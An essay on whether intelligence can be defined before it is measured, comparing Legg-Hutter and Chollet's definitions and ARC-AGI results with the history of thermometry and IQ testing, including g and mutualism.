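Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. A change of that size hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a billion-bit file, but each bit doubles or halves a weight, so the eight-bit changes in this example multiply or divide weights by 256. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a new machine could change which of two agents was more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple.

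Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. One of their proofs uses an environment that never rewards an agent whose first action is the one AIXI would take, and gives full reward forever to any other agent. On some reference machine, this environment gets 99.9% of the weight, so AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also proved that any strategy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, gets nearly the highest possible score on some reference machine.

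Dominance, where one system does at least as well as another at everything, doesn't help here either. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's, and another does the opposite. Because Legg and Hutter include every environment, they can't rank agents by dominance, which is the only kind of comparison that doesn't depend on weights.

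Leike and Hutter call these contrived reference machines unnatural, and the proofs don't show that two ordinary machines would disagree about any agents we care about. But nobody has found a good criterion for a natural machine. The physicist Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. We could instead allow only machines with short translations to and from a standard one, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Legg and Hutter supply the sort of definition that the strong presupposition argument requires, but ranking agents by it still takes a separate decision about which environments count most.

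### The Relativity of AGI

Angshul Majumdar makes the related argument in *The Relativity of AGI* that an agent is an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution (how likely each task is to come up), a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as computing time. The agent must meet nine conditions: breadth, adaptivity, transfer, compositionality, robustness, autonomy, tool use, calibration and adherence to constraints. Breadth, for example, means reaching a set threshold on all but a small share, δ, of the tasks drawn from the distribution.

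Majumdar states seven main theorems, all of them for a fixed resource budget. The first six measure performance from 0 to 1.

| Theorem | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity | none beyond the framework | There are cases in which the same agent is an AGI under one distribution but not under another |
| Fragility | The agent misses the breadth threshold on at least one task | For any η between δ and 1, some distribution that differs from the original by at most η makes the agent fail on breadth |
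| Transfer | The agent adapts to *n* tasks drawn independently from one distribution | The expected gap between its average performance on those tasks and on the whole distribution is at most √(2*I*/*n*), where *I* is the information the adapted agent carries about the *n* tasks |
| No distribution-independent AGI | The family of tasks is finite | An agent's lowest expected performance under any distribution equals its performance on its worst task |
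| No universal robustness | Some permitted change to the tasks lowers performance by more than the allowed amount, with a probability above zero | The agent fails on robustness |
| Externality | The agent misses the breadth threshold on at least one task | For any sample size and any decision rule, there are two distributions, one that makes the agent an AGI and one that doesn't, and the rule is wrong at least half the time on one of them |
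| Undecidability | Agents and tasks have finite descriptions, a program can simulate them, and some agents are AGIs while others aren't | No program can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is an AGI |

Some of these theorems are weaker than Majumdar's summary suggests, and others have flawed proofs. Majumdar writes that "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can stop an agent from being an AGI, but the fragility theorem only covers changes larger than δ. If an agent is allowed to fail 5% of tasks and currently fails none, a 1% change to the distribution can't make it fail on breadth. The transfer theorem covers new tasks from the same distribution, so it doesn't limit how well an agent could transfer its skills to a different family of tasks.

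The robustness theorem holds only if the condition allows no exceptions. An agent that is allowed to fail on 5% of tasks can fail on 1% and still pass. The proof of externality doesn't establish its conclusion either. It compares a distribution in which a failing task never appears with one in which it appears more often than δ allows. If the task makes up 6% of the second distribution, a sample of 100 tasks has about a 99.8% chance of including it, so a tester would have a good chance of noticing the failure.

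The undecidability theorem relies on Rice's theorem, under which, roughly, no program can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given kind of behaviour. Rice's theorem is about programs that may never stop, but Majumdar's agents have limited time, so they always stop. If the list of tasks is finite, a tester could run each agent on all of them, so Rice's theorem need not apply.

The result about an agent's worst task does hold, and it supports both sides. If an agent scores 0.3 on its worst task, a tester can bring its average close to 0.3 by choosing mostly that task. But an agent that scores 0.9 on its worst task will average at least 0.9 under any distribution. Majumdar concludes that forecasting a date for AGI without specifying a distribution is a category error. That seems too strong, since a forecaster could predict when a system will do well on every task in some family, though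 they would still have to say which tasks are in it.

### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill is poor evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can raise it as much as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning, and could probably have learned many other things. A chess program, though, may have got its skill from its programmers. Chollet thinks people who complain about moving goalposts often confuse the intelligence of the programmers with the program they produced.

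Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, each task contributes this amount to a system's score:

value of the task × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over the system's possible courses of training, and then over the tasks. Priors are the part of the solution that the system contains before training starts. Experience is the new and relevant information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is how far the solution needed in the test differs from what the system already has and from the simplest solution that worked in training.

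Suppose two systems start with priors of 0.1 and reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. One needs 0.2 units of experience and the other needs 0.5. Leaving out value and skill, which are the same for both, the first scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and the second scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1, so the first system is twice as intelligent on this task.

Chollet measures priors, experience and difficulty by the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter measure complexity, so nobody can calculate these quantities exactly either. But the two definitions can rank systems differently. A machine that engineers had prepared for a huge range of environments would score well on Legg and Hutter's formula but badly on Chollet's, because it would have little left to learn.

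They also treat simplicity differently. Chollet imagines a system that has to label points on a line. In training it sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but the test includes −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets this right. Chollet concludes that a system preparing for an uncertain future may need more than the shortest program that fits its past data.

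Chollet calls the value of each task "subjective". Someone measuring humanlike intelligence would give a high value to tasks that matter to people and none to other tasks. Someone also has to choose the range of tasks, and Chollet thinks two systems are comparable only within a range they share. He claims that his definition is useful, not that it is the "one true" definition. He therefore accepts much of the weak presupposition argument, and his definition makes clear where it depends on these choices.

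### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows an average of about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, pick out the most common shape, or extend a diagonal line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker then gets a new grid and has three attempts to draw the result exactly.

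The design follows the definition. The puzzles use no language or school knowledge and assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that humans seem to have from birth or soon after. Test-takers get few examples, so they can't make up for slow learning with lots of practice. Every puzzle has its own rule, and 200 of the original 1,000 were secret, so developers couldn't write the solutions into their programs.

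But an ARC score is the percentage of puzzles solved, and it isn't adjusted for priors, experience or the difficulty of each puzzle. Chollet listed these and other weaknesses himself. He had no measure of how much generalisation the puzzles required, and hadn't shown that success on them predicted success at anything else. He worried that the puzzles might overlap enough for a program to find shortcuts. He also thought marking each puzzle right or wrong was too crude, and suggested letting test-takers experiment and counting how much feedback they needed.

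Chollet also wrote in the 2019 paper that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. That rule now looks awkward, because today's language models have been trained on far more text than any person has read, and so shouldn't be tested on ARC at all. A fair reply is that only relevant knowledge counts as a prior in the formula, and knowing Shakespeare doesn't help anyone complete a symmetrical pattern. But practice on thousands of similar puzzles would count, and the score doesn't show how much of that practice a system has had.

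### Three versions and their scores

ARC is now called ARC-AGI-1, and an organisation called ARC Prize runs it and its successors. The second version appeared in 2025. In their paper *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet and colleagues explained that programs could solve many of the original puzzles by brute force, trying huge numbers of possible rules until one fitted, which was the sort of shortcut Chollet had worried about. The new puzzles kept the format but were harder to solve that way.

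ARC Prize also tested the new puzzles on more people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that only two people tried the first version's secret puzzles, scoring 97% and 98%. For the second version, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved each puzzle that ARC Prize kept.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The earlier versions gave test-takers all the information at the start, so they couldn't test exploration. ARC Prize also counts the player's actions and compares the total with the median for people who completed the same level. This is close to the experiment Chollet suggested in 2019, and it fits his definition better than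 a count of correct answers does.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 competition | best entry | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | leading models | under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

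The o3 score comes from Chollet and colleagues' 2025 paper, and the launch score for ARC-AGI-3 comes from ARC Prize's March 2026 paper. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives two other early scores, 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The 95.8% and 100% scores for GPT-6.2 Astra are in ARC Prize's *Results*, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% on the standard setup.

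The two setups differ in what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize, a model on the standard setup keeps only the notes it writes for itself. On the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and software condenses the record when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued in July for switching these features on. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had passed the first level, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two settings on.

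The setup affected GPT-6 Astra's scores more than the amount of reasoning did. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed, but never fell below 96.7% on the adapted one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for announcing an "AGI era" based on the higher score.

Chollet's definition doesn't determine which score to use. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a model that has to rely on its notes is at an unusual disadvantage. But the standard setup treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed on it. The disagreement is about what counts as part of the system and what counts as its equipment, which has to be decided before the formula can be applied.

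Defining efficiency involves a similar choice. On the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. But a full run cost more than $17,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried. If efficiency had been measured in money instead of actions, Astra would almost certainly have lost. Chollet mentions that a definition could also take computing power, time, energy and risk into account, but he chose information because he thought it would help research most.

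### When has a test captured the definition?

All three versions of ARC-AGI come from the same basic idea of intelligence, yet one system can score very differently on them. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89% on the first version, 61.3% on the second and 2.8% on the third, according to ARC Prize. A level scale based on ARC-AGI-1 would have put it near the top, and one based on ARC-AGI-3 near the bottom. Chollet's definition gave the designers good reasons to use unfamiliar puzzles and, later, to count actions, but it didn't specify how many kinds of unfamiliar problem a test needs before a high score means general intelligence.

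Chollet answers that he always intended to revise the tests. He called ARC a "work in progress" in 2019, planned to add puzzles, and expected competitions to expose shortcuts. He hoped that a program that matched humans on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this speculative and compared it with earlier hopes for chess. In a post that Chollet reviewed, ARC Prize also describes the series as "designed to evolve in tandem with frontier AI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a top score wouldn't prove a system was an AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's success. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended.

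This is a good answer to the charge of moving the goalposts, because ARC Prize gave its warning before any system did well. But it also means that no score on any version so far would have counted as AGI. ARC Prize says the series measures the "residual gap" between AI and AGI, so its designers choose problems that are easy for people and hard for current AI. Low initial scores are partly a result of that choice. o3's score of 3% didn't mean it had 3% of a person's intelligence, and the many things it did better than most people had no effect on the score.

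If the aim is to measure a residual gap, designers can stop when nobody can find a problem that ordinary people can solve and AI can't, though they might only have run out of ideas. For the next version, ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself. Members of the public could solve the puzzles and games in the second and third versions without training, but few could pass a test of these abilities.

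## Have other sciences measured something before defining it?

A science can start measuring something before defining it. Physicists had useful thermometers long before anyone could define temperature, and they eventually settled on a definition that everybody uses. Psychologists have tested intelligence for more than a century and still don't agree on what it is.

### Choosing a thermometer without a thermometer

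A liquid thermometer shows the height of a column of liquid. To turn that height into a temperature, we need to know how much the liquid expands with each degree. The obvious way to find out is to record its volume at several known temperatures, but knowing those temperatures already requires a thermometer. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "to do with laws") in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

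The circle would have done little harm if all liquids expanded in the same way, but they don't. Suppose we mark several thermometers 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, and divide the space between the marks into 100 equal parts. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on the book, gives Chang's figures for three liquids:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
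| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

When a mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26. The readings alone can't settle whether mercury rises too fast at low temperatures or water rises too slowly, so an observer's conclusion would depend on which liquid they trusted.

In 1772, the Swiss scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to test thermometers without already having one he could trust. He mixed hot and cold water, reasoning that equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should produce a temperature exactly halfway between the two. He then compared thermometers in a series of such mixtures. On his scale water froze at 0 and boiled at 80, so the halfway mixture should have been at 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury. But he had assumed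 that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. The chemist John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while the mineralogist René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. They could not find out who was right without a thermometer they already trusted.

The marks at 0 and 100 were also hard to set. Thermometer makers needed fixed points, things that always happen at the same temperature. The NYU slides list early candidates, including melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water a person's hand could bear. Even the boiling point of water varied. In 1812 the chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at about 101.2°C in a glass vessel and 100°C in a metal one. De Luc suspected that dissolved air made water boil at a lower temperature. He spent four weeks shaking a flask to get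 the air out, and the water then didn't boil until 112.2°C.

Henry Cavendish, who worked on the problem for the Royal Society of London, recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead of the water, which gave much steadier results. A century later, John Aitken showed that steam can cool below the boiling point without condensing if the air contains no dust, so Cavendish's fixed point had worked partly because ordinary air is dusty.

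### Regnault's test

In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare thermometers using hardly any theory of heat. He argued that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other, a requirement he called comparability.

Mercury thermometers failed the test at high temperatures because their readings depended on the type of glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers agreed much more closely: Regnault filled two with air at different densities, and their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to about 340°C.

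The test assumes little more than that an object has only one temperature at a time. But passing it doesn't prove that a thermometer is right. A batch of identical water thermometers could agree perfectly and all be misleading. Two types of thermometer could also pass the test but disagree with each other, and the test wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Regnault had good grounds for preferring air to mercury, but he hadn't shown that air expands evenly.

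He used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometer to correct for the air in its thin connecting tubes, even though he had just shown that mercury was unreliable. The tubes held so little air that an error in the correction hardly mattered, and the finished instruments agreed with each other.

### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls this sort of progress epistemic iteration, in which people create "successive stages of knowledge, each building on the preceding one". They start with an imperfect standard, use it to make a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

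People first judged temperature by touch. They noticed that liquids expand when things feel hotter, and built thermoscopes, which show which of two things is hotter but don't give a number. They had reason to trust thermoscopes because they mostly agreed with touch, and then relied on them over touch when the two disagreed. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then put both in lukewarm water, it will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope will show no difference. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) gives the example of caves, which are warmer in summer than in winter although they feel cooler. Numbered thermometers came next, followed by better fixed points and Regnault's comparisons.

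The definition of temperature came near the end, around 1850, when William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out how to define it without referring to any particular liquid or gas. He imagined a perfectly efficient engine that takes in heat from something hot and gives out some of it to something cold. The ratio of the two temperatures is the ratio of those two amounts of heat. If the engine takes in 400 joules and gives out 300, the temperatures are in the ratio 4 to 3, for example 400 and 300 kelvins. Nobody can build such an engine, but the theory also implied how an ideal gas would behave, so physicists could correct air thermometers for the differences between real air and an ideal gas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the kelvin is now defined by fixing the value of a constant of nature, without referring to any particular substance.

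Philosophers disagree about what this process achieves. Chang thinks later standards are better because they fit better with everything else scientists do, and that we can't check whether they are closer to the truth. Isaac replies that scientists often reach the same precise number by methods that rest on different theories. For example, they measured the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance from the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid, from the electric charge on drops of oil, and from the blue of the sky. He thinks such agreement would be very unlikely unless the number reflected something real. Agreement between different methods is important in both views.

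Without such agreement, a measurement can go badly wrong. In 1782, the potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, which would have boiled the mercury in an ordinary thermometer, so he measured how much small pieces of clay shrank in them. He then used a piece of silver to link his scale to Fahrenheit's. According to the NYU slides, his conversion put the melting point of cast iron at nearly 18,000°F, while the modern figure is about 2,100 to 2,200°F. Chang points out that each rival method, such as measuring the expansion of platinum or the amount of ice melted by a hot object, was as poorly established as Wedgwood's. Their main advantage was that they roughly agreed with one another.

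### Binet's practical test

Intelligence testing also began with a rough standard. The French authorities wanted to identify children who needed special teaching, and in 1905 the psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon produced a series of short tasks in order of difficulty. They later grouped the tasks by the age at which most children could do them. Binet had an account of intelligence, which he thought was good judgement at its core, but he mainly wanted to sort children for schooling. He warned that his scale ranked children and didn't measure intelligence as a ruler measures length.

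In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) described how American psychologists built their own version, the Stanford-Binet, by making up puzzles and trying them on children. If about 60% of twelve-year-olds could do a puzzle but only 20% of eleven-year-olds could, it became a test for age twelve. One task was to define words such as "justice". "It's what you get when you go to court" was a correct answer, and "to be honest" was a wrong one.

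Lippmann's objection resembles the presupposition argument. He wrote that people have learned to isolate length and weight, but intelligence is "an exceedingly complicated notion which nobody has as yet succeeded in defining", so nobody knew whether the puzzles tested it. Older children can generally reason better than younger ones, which gave the testers a rough standard, much like the skin's sense of hot and cold in thermometry. But children also get taller and learn more facts as they grow up, so improvement with age doesn't show that a puzzle tests intelligence.

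### How Spearman extracted g

A year before Binet's test appeared, the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's results in subjects including classics, French, mathematics and music. Children who did well in one tended to do well in the others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in nearly all mental tests. Spearman explained this pattern by supposing that each result depends partly on a general factor, which he called *g*, and partly on something specific to the test.

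To extract g, psychologists start from the correlations between tests. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Suppose four tests have these invented correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | | |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | |
| Memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

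Each test's correlation with g is its "loading". If two tests correlate only because of g, their correlation is the product of their loadings. The square of vocabulary's loading is therefore 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. Dividing vocabulary's correlations with the other tests by 0.9 gives loadings of 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for memory.

We can then check the model. It predicts a correlation of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 between arithmetic and memory, and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 between puzzles and memory. Both match the table, so a single factor is enough. If the correlation between puzzles and memory had been 0.7, we would have needed another factor to explain the difference. Real scores usually need more factors, which is why later models, such as the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, put several broad abilities below g.

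To estimate a person's g, psychologists add up the test scores and give more weight to tests with higher loadings. The weights come from the data rather than from anyone's opinion about which abilities matter most. This only partly avoids the problem of weighting, because somebody still has to choose the tests, and the calculation can't account for an ability they leave out, such as music.

### "What the tests test"

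In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what the tests test. He offered this as a starting point, until "further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". He wished psychologists had chosen a more technical word, since the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" is much broader, and he mentioned that some competent army surgeons had done badly on the army's intelligence tests. His definition has a poor reputation, and Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, call it "empty and circular". Terman (1921), in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, had already warned against defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass a particular test.

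In 1927, the physicist Percy Bridgman defended a stricter view, known as operationalism. He held that a concept means nothing more than the operations we use to measure it. We measure the distance to a goalpost with a tape and the distance to a star with light, so for him these were, strictly speaking, two concepts. He allowed people to use one name for both in practice, as long as the methods gave the same results where they overlapped.

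Applied to intelligence, this would mean that the Stanford-Binet and the army tests measure different kinds of intelligence, and that every revision of a test creates another kind. No test could be inaccurate, because each would perfectly measure its own quantity. Psychologists who replace a badly chosen question think they are improving the test, but they would be changing what it measures.

Chang objects that people can understand a concept even where they cannot measure it. Wedgwood's readers understood the question of how hot a kiln was, and could doubt his answer, before anyone had a reliable instrument for measuring it. His objection seems right, and it makes Boring's version more sensible than Bridgman's. Boring's definition is empty if psychologists stop there, but the first thermometer makers started with something just as limited.

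Attempts to go further have had mixed success. In 1921, the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading psychologists to define intelligence for a symposium, *Intelligence and Its Measurement*. Thorndike called it the power of giving good responses "from the point of view of truth or fact". Thurstone called it the capacity to hold back an instinctive reaction and change it by imagining alternatives, and wasn't sure anybody had ever measured intelligence as such. Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986, and about two dozen theorists gave about two dozen different definitions. The answers did overlap, with learning and adapting to one's surroundings prominent both times. In 1986 the experts added metacognition, the understanding and control of one's own thinking.

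Experts have agreed more on a definition since the 1990s. *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* quotes one that it says most but not all experts now accept. The definition describes intelligence as a very general capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly, "among other things". It would probably satisfy most people in a conversation, but it doesn't specify what the other things are or how much each ability counts.

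### What IQ scores predict

Thorndike judged a test score by how well it predicted a person's performance at other intellectual tasks. He expected scores to predict book learning rather accurately, work with machines or crops less accurately, and dealings with people less accurately still.

By this standard IQ tests do fairly well. In *Intelligence*, a 1996 report for the American Psychological Association, Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues put the correlation between IQ and school grades at about 0.5, total years of education at about 0.55, and job performance at roughly 0.3 to 0.5. If scores and grades follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means that, of two pupils picked at random, the one with the higher IQ will have the better grades about two times out of three, compared with half the time for guessing. So IQ scores help predict grades, but other things account for about three-quarters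 of the variation.

*An Alternative View on the Measurement of Intelligence and Its History* (2019) calls IQ a success because of its predictive value and a failure because "we do not know precisely what it is measuring". Predictive value alone can't show what a test measures. Parents' income also predicts school grades, for example, but it doesn't measure the child's intelligence.

### Rival explanations of g

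Boring compared intelligence to the power of an engine and special abilities to the machines it drives. On this view, g is a single cause that raises or lowers all of a person's scores. Researchers have looked for this cause in the brain, for example in how fast nerves carry signals. Sternberg and Kaufman describe a 1992 report that found correlations of about 0.4 between IQ and signal speed in an arm nerve. Two years later, one of the researchers couldn't repeat the result. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues say in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017) that a century of research has produced no agreement about where g comes from.

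A second explanation is that every test draws on many small mental processes, and any two tests share some of them. Scores would then correlate even if the processes were unrelated. Godfrey Thomson proposed this in 1916, and Kovacs and Conway (2019) defend a newer version called process overlap theory. Critics reply that some very narrow tests load highly on g, and that brain damage can impair one ability without affecting the rest.

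Van der Maas and colleagues prefer a third explanation, mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary finds it easier to learn to reason, for example, and reasoning helps the child work out new words. They borrowed their equation from models of animal populations:

growth of ability *i* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* Σ *Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ*/*Kᵢ*, summed over every other ability *j*

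Here *xᵢ* is the current level of ability *i*, *aᵢ* is how fast it grows, *Kᵢ* is the limit it would reach on its own, and *Mᵢⱼ* is how much ability *j* helps it. With two abilities, growth stops when the level of each equals its own limit plus *M* times the level of the other.

Suppose *M* is 0.2. Ann has limits of 10 for vocabulary and 6 for reasoning, and ends up with 11.7 and 8.3. Ben has a limit of 10 for both and ends up with 12.5 for both. His vocabulary is better than hers only because his higher reasoning ability helped it more. In a large group, vocabulary and reasoning would therefore be positively correlated even if their limits were unrelated, and psychologists could extract a g from the scores even though no single cause had produced it.

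Critics of mutualism say that g seems stable from about age three, whereas the model implies that correlations should start low and grow. Defenders of mutualism dispute this. Correlations between adults' scores can't settle the matter, because simple versions of mutualism and the single-cause theory predict exactly the same correlations. Van der Maas and colleagues think all three explanations may be partly right.

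*Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014) gives the example of several mediocre thermometers in different places. Their readings will share a common factor, temperature, which causes them. A stock market index also summarises many numbers, but it doesn't cause share prices to rise. The paper argues that if mutualism is true, IQ is an index, and Boring was right that intelligence is what the tests measure. No set of tests would then be the correct one. Psychologists would choose whichever set predicted what they cared about, and might even include the number of books a person owns.

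### The Flynn effect

During the twentieth century, average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, the political scientist who documented it. Test publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test, which hides the rise. Over fifty years the rise adds up to about 15 points, so a person who scored 100 on a new test would have scored about 115 by the old standard, higher than 84% of the earlier group.

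Flynn doubted that people had become that much more intelligent in two generations. Scores had risen especially fast in the Netherlands, and he pointed out that nobody had noticed the large increase in Dutch geniuses that such a rise implied. He thought the tests measured a kind of abstract problem-solving that is only loosely related to intelligence. Others think the improvement was at least partly real and credit better nutrition, longer schooling or a more complicated world. People may also have become used to taking tests.

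If a garden thermometer's readings rose three degrees a decade, we could compare it with other kinds of thermometer to find out whether the garden had warmed or the instrument had drifted. Psychologists compare intelligence tests and find that scores rose much more on some than on others. But to decide whether intelligence has risen, they would have to know which tests matter most, and the experts don't agree on that.

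### Which case do AI levels resemble?

DeepMind's levels are like a thermoscope, since they rank systems without measuring the distance between them. People used thermoscopes without a definition of temperature, so the lack of a definition of intelligence doesn't by itself discredit the levels.

Regnault's test would be worth trying on DeepMind's levels. Two teams could independently choose tasks according to DeepMind's principles and see whether they place the same AI systems at the same levels. This wouldn't require a theory of intelligence. I expect the teams would often disagree, because the principles don't specify the tasks or the pass mark.

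Disagreement between AI tests may also differ in kind from disagreement between thermometers. The thermometers in Chang's table give different numbers but rank any two objects in the same order, while a chess test and a conversation test rank Stockfish and ChatGPT in opposite orders. An object has only one temperature at a time, so when two thermometers disagree, at least one must be wrong, and physicists can look for the fault and correct it. The chess test and the conversation test can both be right, so better instruments won't remove their disagreement and epistemic iteration has nothing to correct.

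Cupples (2018), in *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, draws a similar contrast between temperature and quality of life. Measuring either one involves the same circularity at the start, because researchers have to link something they can observe to something they can't. Scientists could standardise the meaning of temperature, and they arrived at a theory and definite values. Cupples argues, following the philosopher Leah McClimans, that nobody can do this for quality of life, because new questions always arise about what it involves in a particular situation. For example, losing a finger may matter far more to a pianist than to an accountant, and a questionnaire that gave both the same score would not reflect that difference.

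Intelligence seems closer to quality of life in this respect. Sternberg and Kaufman report that parents in Kenya regard responsible participation in family life as part of intelligence, and that a word for intelligence in Zimbabwe, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious. In San José, California, Latino parents emphasised social skills more than Asian or Anglo parents did. Teachers there emphasised cognitive skills, and the groups of children whose parents agreed with the teachers did better at school. A more accurate test wouldn't settle which parents were right.

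On the other hand, people once used "hot" and "cold" loosely too. A metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same drawer, and physicists decided that this wasn't a difference in temperature. Psychologists and AI researchers could give "intelligence" a narrower meaning, as zoologists did with "fish". Narrowing the meaning worked for temperature because the remaining observations were so consistent with each other. Human test scores correlate to some extent, which is why g exists, but AI systems needn't have the same pattern of abilities as people.

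The answer also depends on which part of DeepMind's scale we mean. Its ratings of narrow systems are more like temperature. For example, chess players can settle which of two programs is stronger by having them play many games, and different ways of arranging the games usually give the same answer. The scale's ratings of general systems are more like quality of life, because they depend on which abilities people think matter.

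The top of the scale has the same problem Wedgwood had with his kilns. Levels 2 to 4 compare a system with skilled adults, but once it is better than everyone, no people are left to compare it with. Two Level 5 systems could be very different and still get the same rating. To tell them apart, testers would need new measures that agree with the old ones where they overlap, and with each other beyond that point.

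Some philosophers think concepts like quality of life need several measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt that poverty, for example, has too many aspects to capture in a single number, so researchers should use a table of indicators or choose different measures for different purposes. For AI, that would mean a profile like the one Burnell and colleagues propose, if people could agree on which abilities to list.

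## Can a list of human mental abilities supply the missing account?

A profile of an AI system needs a list of abilities, and psychologists already have one. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges human mental abilities in three layers. Spearman's g is at the top. Broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and speed come next, and each covers several narrow ones. Reasoning, for instance, includes induction, which means working out a rule from examples. Psychologists built the theory from more than a century of test results, and nearly all the major IQ tests now follow it.

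AI researchers who adopted this list would have an account of intelligence that they hadn't made up themselves. People could still reject it, but they would have to dispute a large body of evidence about human minds.

### A Definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and how good it is at each. Its 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the frequent sceptic Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists behind CHC theory. They turned the theory's broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI score", and estimated scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

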